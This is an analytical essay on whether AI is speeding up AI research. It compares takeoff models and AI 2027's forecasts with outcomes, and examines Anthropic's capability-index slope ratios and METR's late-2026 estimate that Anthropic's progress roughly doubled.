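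Whether progress explodes in the third stage depends on b, the ratio of the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes to the time the previous doubling took. b excludes further gains from coding or extra compute in order to isolate the effect of research taste. It was about 0.7 in the AI 2027 model, and its median in the new model is 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, a b of 0.7 would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months, while a b of 1.2 would allow only about three in two years. At the median, doublings slow down, but b is below 1 in 38% of the new simulations, so an explosion is still quite likely.

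*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) examines the same possibility with compute held fixed. According to the AI Futures Project, it estimates returns mainly from the decline over time in the compute AI systems need to reach the same performance. It then raises the estimate because better algorithms also bring new capabilities, and expresses all the gains as an increase in the number of parallel AI workers.

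The result depends on the ratio r from the research model described earlier. In the simplest version, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.89 if r is 1.2 and 1.19 if r is 0.8, so a modest error in r could change the prediction from fading progress to an explosion. The calculation starts when AI fully automates AI research, so it doesn't predict benchmark scores for 2023–2026.

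### Forecasts without a takeoff model

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot survey from August 2025. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed 8 experts with experience forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

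METR also asked what would happen if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. But the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

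The forecast can come true only if the two-year period begins by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's broken-line fit gave a rate of 8.3 ECI points a year before spring 2024. If that rate had been the same since 2018 and an ECI point corresponds to a fixed multiple of effective compute, a threefold acceleration means about 25 points a year for two years. The best public models have gained 14.2 points a year since September 2024, which is 1.7 times the earlier rate.

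According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was multiplying the labour going into AI research by 1.7.

These two numbers are compatible. In Tadepalli's formula, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55, so 1.7 times the labour gives 1.34 times the progress if compute for experiments stays the same. If algorithms supply half of all progress, overall progress is about 1.17 times as fast.

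### Predictions and outcomes

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had forecast. That figure is an average across categories such as revenue and compute. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%.

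Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the AI-driven speed-up at a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027. It derived this figure from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. The result is quite different from the earlier grades, but those averaged many measures, while this comparison uses a single measure at a single company, and METR's estimate is uncertain and disputed.

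| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Davidson: about 1.3-fold | Threefold to tenfold, depending on the estimate |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI 2027: 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | AI 2027: published graph | 0.66 times the forecast pace |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | AI 2027: corrected path | 1.04 times the forecast pace |
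| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | AI 2027: about three working weeks | Too long for METR's tasks before November |
| Largest training run, around the end of 2025 | AI 2027: 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times GPT-4's | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | AI 2027: $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | AI 2027: $55 billion | About $60 billion if OpenAI's revenue tripled |
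| Overall speed-up from AI, 2026 | Greenblatt: 1.15–1.3 | About 1.7 at Anthropic by autumn, as Lifland and colleagues read METR |
| Overall speed-up from AI, end of 2026 | AI 2027: about 1.45 | The same estimate of 1.7 |

*The end-of-2026 revenue outcome extends the lower of the growth rates that Todd reported for OpenAI.*

The two rows for time horizons at the end of 2025 differ because the graph published with AI 2027 contained an error. The corrected path is a central trajectory from the original timelines model, and it reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Actual time horizons were slightly ahead of that path.

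AI 2027 gave a multiplier of 1.9 for algorithmic progress alone at the end of 2026. If algorithms account for half of progress and training compute keeps its usual pace, the overall speed-up is the average of 1.9 and 1, or 1.45. By the same reasoning, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4. The scenario passes 2.4 around the start of 2027, so this simple conversion gives a lead of only a month or two. The five-month lead therefore depends heavily on how one converts between the two measures.

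Compute growth mostly matched the scenario, but the size of the largest training run may be an exception. The AI Futures Project estimated that by early 2026 no leading company had run a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but stressed that companies reveal little about this. If the estimate is right, capabilities nearly kept pace with the scenario even though models were trained with much less compute than it projected. Better algorithms or heavier training after pretraining could explain this, as could mistaken assumptions about how much compute the scenario's models needed.

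### Why the early record fits such different futures

Most of AI 2027's correct predictions don't test the feedback loop it predicts, in which AI speeds up AI research. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. They adjusted those trends upward for AI-assisted research mostly from 2027 on. A forecaster who expected no intelligence explosion could have extended the same trends and predicted revenue and time horizons equally well.

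The AI Futures Model also changes as new data arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon required for full coding automation from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had performed strongly.

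Updating forecasts like this is sensible, but it makes them a weak test of recursive self-improvement. A forecaster can match faster progress by changing the time-horizon trend or the required horizon, without changing the assumed strength of the feedback. A fair test would require holding the inputs fixed, recording the forecasts, and comparing them with later data before adjusting anything.

Agreement between methods can also be misleading. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, coding speed and revenue gave nearly the same date for full coding automation. The model turned all three into dates using the same forecasts for compute and algorithms, so an error in those forecasts would affect all three dates. The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit their existing views.

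If progress without AI's help is 14 ECI points a year, Greenblatt's range gives 16 to 18 points for 2026. AI 2027 has the overall speed-up rising from 1.25 to 1.45 during the year, which gives about 19. The difference between AI 2027 and no help from AI is then about 5 points, less than the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5.

Models in which progress explodes and models in which it fizzles out could be even more alike than this. Two simulations can have identical speed-ups until AI fully automates research, then diverge because b is 0.7 in one and 1.2 in the other. Their benchmark scores for 2023–2026 would be the same. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed over the following year and thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more.

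### Where the models first differ

The earliest difference is in how much AI speeds up research and how quickly that speed-up grows. Scores reflect the difference only later, as the extra progress builds up. Suppose two companies would each gain 14 ECI points a year without AI, and AI gives one an overall speed-up of 1.2 and the other 1.7. They would then gain 16.8 and 23.8 points a year, so their scores would take about 11 months to differ by 6.4 points, the width of Fable 5's interval. With a good measurement of the speed-up itself, we could tell the companies apart at the start.

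This is why METR's estimate changed the forecasts so much. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Forecasters who had not expected full automation before 2028, despite years of rising benchmark scores, now put it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

A single estimate of the speed-up still leaves a wide range of dates for full automation of AI research. When Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because the speed-up had risen faster than that in most simulations that reached 1.7. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

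The growth rate matters because a small speed-up may have to double several times before it becomes large. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that full coding automation would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19. These 4.2 doublings would take 21 months, until May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, they would take 15 months.

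Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a faster rise in uplift, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But that period included the unusually strong Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but if growing enthusiasm made them exaggerate more over time, the true rise was slower.

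A large speed-up today would be stronger evidence about when full automation arrives than about whether an explosion follows. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, 17% of all simulations had a b below 0.7, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. By Bayes' rule, reaching a superhuman coder in 2027 is about 2.6 times as likely in a simulation with a b below 0.7 as in the others. Such an early arrival would therefore be moderate evidence for a b below 0.7, but part of that link comes from the modellers' assumption that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in research taste.

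The most useful early measurement for telling mild futures from explosive ones is how much research taste improves with each increase in effective compute. In the model, b is below 1 only if taste improves fast enough relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers can measure this before full automation by giving successive AI models the same research decisions and comparing their choices with those of experienced people.

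P-Zero Research has begun to do this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports P-Zero's preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. Because of this work, Lifland slightly raised an estimate of how fast taste improves. AI seems to do better on these tasks than on the tests of open-ended research described earlier, perhaps because the most important research decisions are the hardest to verify.

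## The jump at Anthropic in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its progress had sped up, and argued that human researchers, rather than AI, were responsible. This appears to be the first time a developer has used a capability index to try to work out the cause of an acceleration.

Anthropic had to take a position because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. The company uses its internal index, the AECI, as a first check. It reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. If progress has sped up, the company looks into the cause. The first inference is weak because even a doubling can go undetected in a short record for six months or more.

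### How the slope ratio works

Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new company record, and used the settings at which each scored best. It fitted one line to the scores before a chosen break and another to the scores after it, then divided the late slope by the early one. It tried three breaks, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. These are the slopes behind the two extremes:

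| Break placed at | Released | Early slope | Late slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

*Slopes in AECI points a year.*

The early slopes are nearly the same, so almost all the difference comes from the late ones. The method has no separate term for a jump. If Mythos Preview jumped above the old line, the whole jump counts towards the late slope, and the less time has passed since the break, the steeper that slope becomes. Roughly,

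slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × τ)

where J is the height of the new model above the old line, b is the old slope and τ is the time since the break in years. In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old line with a slope of 13.6. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, which gives a ratio of 2.2. Opus 4.6 came out two months before, which gives 3.6. These don't exactly match the published ratios, because the scores changed between editions and the earlier models don't lie exactly on the line. But they show how one jump can produce two such different results.

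The ratio also depends on the release date. If Mythos Preview had come out a month later with the same score, the ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6. If progress had returned to its old pace after the release, the ratio measured from the same break would have fallen to about 1.4 after a year, whereas a lasting doubling of the slope would have kept it at 2. In April, a single new score largely determined the late slope, so even a ratio of 4.3 wasn't enough to establish whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

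Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and said it didn't know whether later models would continue the faster trend.

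### Why Anthropic credited human research

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. The most direct was that the company could trace the gains to particular research advances. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time.

Outsiders couldn't check this explanation because Anthropic kept the advances secret. The company gave some external reviewers more detail, but when it described their work, it reported how well the model did on research tasks, not whether the reviewers accepted the explanation. Interviews about a few large advances could also miss smaller contributions by AI. If AI agents had helped run thousands of routine experiments, the people interviewed might not have counted that work as part of the advances.

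Anthropic also pointed out that a rise in scores up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI help must have come from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it is correct. But it doesn't rule out that Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 contributed to the acceleration.

The other two reasons also depended on internal evidence. Staff reported large productivity gains, but Anthropic estimated that these would less than double the overall pace because experiments also need compute. The company also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had looked mainly into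 the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

Outsiders could therefore check the logic of Anthropic's argument but hardly any of the evidence. It was still plausible that AI had not caused a doubling, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were much weaker research assistants than Mythos Preview, but there was much less support for the claim that AI had contributed nothing important.

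### METR's review of the February argument

Before it introduced the slope ratio, Anthropic relied mainly on staff surveys and its own experience using the models. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion.

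METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In one place, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

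METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. The April system card does address this case, since the threshold covers any doubling of progress due to AI. However, the main reason Anthropic gave for deciding that Mythos Preview stayed below the threshold was that the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and it considered a large acceleration unlikely without such replacement. Research can speed up considerably without full automation, so evidence about replacement can't establish how fast research is progressing.

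The April card included another small survey, of 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

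### Other explanations for the jump

Mythos Preview's score may have been too high by chance, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. In June, Anthropic put the model's best version at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The whole interval is above the earlier trend line, which was at roughly 153 when the model came out.

But the interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Each refit shares most of its data with the full index, so the results vary less than they would with a new set of benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives half the true sampling error. If the same holds for the AECI, the lower end of the interval would be about 153.5, barely above the old line. On the evidence available in April, a real jump was still more likely than not, and later models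 made chance a much less plausible explanation.

Todd suggested that Anthropic might simply have caught up with its rivals. The AECI trend includes only Anthropic's models, so closing a gap with other companies would look like an acceleration. Outside estimates supported this explanation. They put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public ECI, roughly in line with Epoch AI's trend, which stood at about 159.5 on that date.

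Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics had more influence at the top of the public index. A reader replied that the two results weren't independent, because the public estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores. If so, the results disagree mainly because one compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models, which it was far ahead of, and the other compares it with the industry's trend, which it only about matched. Catching up with the industry explains that difference, but not how Anthropic caught up so quickly.

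The choice of benchmarks could also have made the jump look larger. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. After correcting a fault in the test, Anthropic reported average speed-ups of 16-fold for Opus 4.5, 31-fold for Opus 4.6 and 61-fold for Mythos Preview. The result nearly doubled in ten weeks and again in the next nine, so Mythos Preview mostly continued an existing trend on this test. This is a single task, and the results depend partly on whether a model keeps looking for improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 33-fold, less than Opus 4.7's 51-fold, because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements.

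An unusually large training run is another plausible cause. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. If AECI points correspond to compute in the same way as ECI points, a lead of 5.8 points would require about 2.4 times the effective compute expected from the trend. A model five times larger could easily have used that much, but price is only a rough guide to size, and Anthropic hasn't published the model's training compute.

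The size explanation and Anthropic's could both be right. Anthropic's researchers may have found a method that made a larger model worth training, in which case the method and the extra compute both caused the jump.

### What Opus 4.7 could and couldn't show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card put the new model 1.0 points above the old trend, within the trend's normal error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as evidence that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size, and added that Anthropic had probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models.

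If the jump had come from a method that worked equally well at every model size, and Anthropic had already used it for Opus 4.7, that model should also have scored well above the old line. It did not, which is some evidence that the jump came from size, or from a method that mainly helps large models.

But Opus 4.7 doesn't show whether the jump was a one-time event. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. Any improvements that Mythos Preview helped find would probably have come too late for Opus 4.7's main training. Opus 4.7 also didn't set a company record, so Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. A steeper trend among the largest models could have continued without affecting Opus 4.7.

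Opus 4.7's score doesn't show whether Mythos Preview helped a great deal in developing it or hardly at all. Companies often use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one. If Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the old line without that data.

### The models that followed

Later models were a better test. Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar counterpart. In these models' system cards, Anthropic based its argument on how far each model was above the old trend line rather than on a new slope ratio.

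| Model | System card | June edition of AECI | September edition of AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | – |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | – | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | – | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

*Brackets give Anthropic's 95% intervals.*

Nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Fable 5 scored 2.4 points higher. That is a rate of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the rate before Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upward and that the result was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

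That conclusion was too strong in June. If the slope had doubled, Fable 5 would have gained 4.7 points instead of 2.4, and the 2.3-point difference is well inside Fable 5's interval. Anthropic's staff also had less than four months to use Mythos Preview for research before Fable 5 came out, and the largest training runs alone can take three months.

By September, the evidence for a level shift was better. Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Fable 5 in the same edition of the index. The two gains since Mythos Preview added up to 4.9 points in 21 weeks. The old slope would have given 5.5 points in that time, and twice that slope would have given 11. Anthropic now described the jump as a one-time event that had moved the whole trend upward without permanently speeding up progress. Moving to a larger class of model and continuing to use it would produce this pattern, as would finding a single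 new method, or catching up with rivals and then matching their pace.

Opus 5 shows that size can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had stayed on the old line, but Opus 5 was about five points above it. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, but it was roughly as strong, and Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* that it was faster and cost half as much. So in three and a half months, Anthropic had brought most of Mythos Preview's lead to a cheaper model. Anthropic may have trained the smaller model on the larger one's output or applied the same research advances to it.

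A steady slope doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, because progress might have slowed without it. This undermines the assumption behind Anthropic's first check, that AI can't be speeding up research unless overall progress accelerates. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress. Anthropic also reported early signs of a possible acceleration, and said its internal measures would be slow to register a recent one.

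In METR's tests before release, Fable 5.1 did far better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a shortened version of the NanoGPT training task. METR considered this consistent with above-trend gains in some research skills. But it thought Anthropic might have trained the model for similar tasks, and it found the model still below expert level on work that required judgment.

The release of Claude Fable 5.2 then gave new reason to doubt that the April jump was a one-time event. Its public ECI score was 8 points above that of Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, while the public trend would give a gain of about 3 points in that time. Changes to the index may account for part of the extra 5 points. A larger model is a less likely cause this time, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than Fable 5.1's and reports that the model produces text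 up to 30% faster.

Jumps that recur regularly would steepen Anthropic's trend rather than just raise its level once. If Anthropic gained an extra 5 points every seven months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, it would progress about 8 or 9 points a year faster, a slope ratio of about 1.6. Two jumps are too few to establish this pattern, and the first showed up mainly on Anthropic's own index.

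Anthropic decided that Fable 5.2 was also below its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, because METR had estimated days earlier that AI research at Anthropic was going almost twice as fast.

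## METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 and the rival explanation

METR's estimate comes from a study it conducted inside Anthropic and published on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks from mid-August holding about fifteen interviews and examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

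METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgment.

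### The measured change in slope

The main public evidence is the AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that redraws METR's chart in several ways, puts the new slope at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an old slope of about 15 points a year, which is consistent with the early slopes in Anthropic's April system card.

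The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would be 1.6.

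When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing it with them would understate a real speed-up. Catching up with the leading company would also lower the ratio. If Anthropic began the year five points behind that company and ended it level, five of its 29 points would not have advanced the industry's frontier.

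### Why unreleased models matter

After Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's public models up to Fable 5.1 improved at about the old pace, which suggested a one-time jump. METR added unreleased models and dated each model by when Anthropic's staff could first use it. Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, up from the figure of about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

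A ratio of 1.9 doesn't by itself rule out a single jump. Suppose the old pace of 15 points a year had continued, apart from a jump of 5.8 points when Mythos Preview entered internal use in late February. If models came out at even intervals, a line fitted to the scores from October 2025 to October 2026 would be 7 or 8 points a year steeper than the underlying pace. The slope ratio would then be about 1.5, which is the bottom of METR's interval.

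Scores from later models are more useful for telling a single jump from a lasting change in slope. After a single jump, scores should stay about 6 points above the old trend. If the slope nearly doubled in October 2025, they should be about 14 points above it a year later. This 8-point difference is larger than the distance from Fable 5.1's score to either end of its 95% interval, so even a few strong models from September and October could make a lasting change much more plausible. Public models alone provided no scores at the top of Anthropic's range for those last weeks.

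However, the chart has fewer independent models than it seems to. One unreleased model and an early version of another have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained systems. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

Fable 5.2 was probably also among the unreleased models, since Anthropic released it eleven days after METR's visit ended. Its record ECI score, which is based on a different set of benchmarks, therefore supports METR's measurement but may not be evidence of further progress after October.

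### What METR judged and what Anthropic withheld

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its slope. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced its start in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The table separates the measurement from the judgments.

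| Finding | Basis | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AECI slope 1.9 times the old one | Scores of public and unreleased models | The fit to the published chart, but not the scores behind it |
| Training compute not the cause | Anthropic's internal data | Very little |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks about doubled | Judgment from the AECI and redacted evidence | Only the part that rests on the AECI |
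| Non-AI factors important in late 2025 | Judgment | Very little |
| AI responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration | Judgment, called substantially uncertain | Nothing beyond its consistency with public evidence |
| No obvious bottleneck over the next year | Judgment | Very little |

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

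Full access wouldn't necessarily settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. According to dprkay, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted brought up hiring, with one ranking it first among the causes and the other in the top two. Another researcher favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

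According to the report, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right about the 80%, most of the speed-up came from people working with AI. That is still RSI in the broad sense, but it is well short of full automation.

Readers also have to trust the people who ran the study and the data they received. Donations fund METR, and Anthropic did not pay it but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged a more general pressure not to criticise a company's redactions, since doing so could lead to it losing access in future. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to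 Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew from a planned examination of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, and the examination never took place. That information might have helped test Tadepalli's argument that extra research compute explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't refute that argument, because companies use most of their research compute for experiments.

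### One speed-up at each company

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed effect of reasoning training. nostalgebraist separates the public ECI record by company and finds that the rate of improvement changed once at each. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025.

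On this account, OpenAI's acceleration carried it past its rivals, so the industry's trend became much the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic improved slightly faster than OpenAI both before and after their respective breaks. Once Anthropic sped up, it caught up and became the leader.

The argument relies on the absence of a second speedup at OpenAI. If coding agents had doubled the pace of research in late 2025, one might expect OpenAI, which also had strong agents, to have reached about four times its original pace. Instead, the industry's best score rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. Agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with the first speedup, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to explain a similar speedup at Anthropic differently.

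METR partly agrees, saying that other factors played an important role in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, also thinks progress may have sped up at first for a mixture of reasons. The disagreement is mostly about what has kept progress fast since then.

### Comparing the two explanations with the evidence

The timing of the break favours nostalgebraist's explanation. To have caused an acceleration in October 2025, AI would have had to help with research on models finished around then, and most of that research took place in the spring and summer. GPT-5, which came out in August, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Agents of that strength could save researchers some time, but they are unlikely to have caused a doubling.

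Anthropic was already using reasoning training by February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could reason at length. The explanation therefore requires a delay between adopting the method and using it on a large scale. That is plausible, because most of OpenAI's gains also seem to have come from scaling up after its first reasoning model, but OpenAI scaled up in only a few months.

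Reinforcement learning could have a large enough effect to explain Anthropic's new pace. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3. The two models were about equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning. o3 came out about eleven months after GPT-4o, so OpenAI gained points at nearly Anthropic's new pace without a much better pretrained model.

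METR's finding on training compute may or may not count against the explanation, because the redactions make it impossible to tell whether METR meant total compute or compute for reinforcement learning. If Anthropic had simply scaled up reinforcement learning, the compute for that stage should have grown unusually fast around the time of the break. METR could have checked this, because Anthropic gave it figures for training compute in each domain. But if the finding refers to total compute, Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the total.

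The similar size of the two breaks is weak evidence that they had the same cause. Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and METR's for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so changes of different sizes could both look like a doubling. The estimate of the earlier doubling also depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score.

The skills that the AECI measures don't help to separate the explanations either. It mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks, which reasoning training would be expected to improve and AI-assisted research could also improve.

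Later points on the curve should eventually be more useful. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of its training budget. dprkay thinks that share is probably very high already and may be impossible to double again. If a growing contribution from AI is the cause, the pace should hold or increase. But OpenAI kept up its faster pace for about two years, so another year of fast progress at Anthropic would not refute nostalgebraist's explanation.

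Both explanations could be true at different times. Reasoning training could have caused most of the acceleration in late 2025, and AI could have replaced its contribution as the gains from scaling slowed. The AECI would then follow a fairly straight line even though the cause had changed. METR's judgments that other factors mattered early and that AI matters most now fit this sequence. The public evidence is consistent with it but doesn't establish it.

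### A jump and a smaller change in slope

A middle view is that Mythos Preview brought a real jump and progress also sped up. After allowing for the jump, dprkay finds that a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the AECI scores quite well.

This adds up to nearly the same progress over the year as METR's single change in slope. With an old slope of 15, the scores would rise by about 5 points between October and late February, jump by 5.8, and then rise by about 16 more by October. The total is about 27 points, compared with 28.5 for a slope ratio of 1.9. Afterwards, the two paths would diverge by only about 4 points a year. They would need well over a year to move 6 points apart, which is roughly the width of the 90% interval for a single new model on the ECI.

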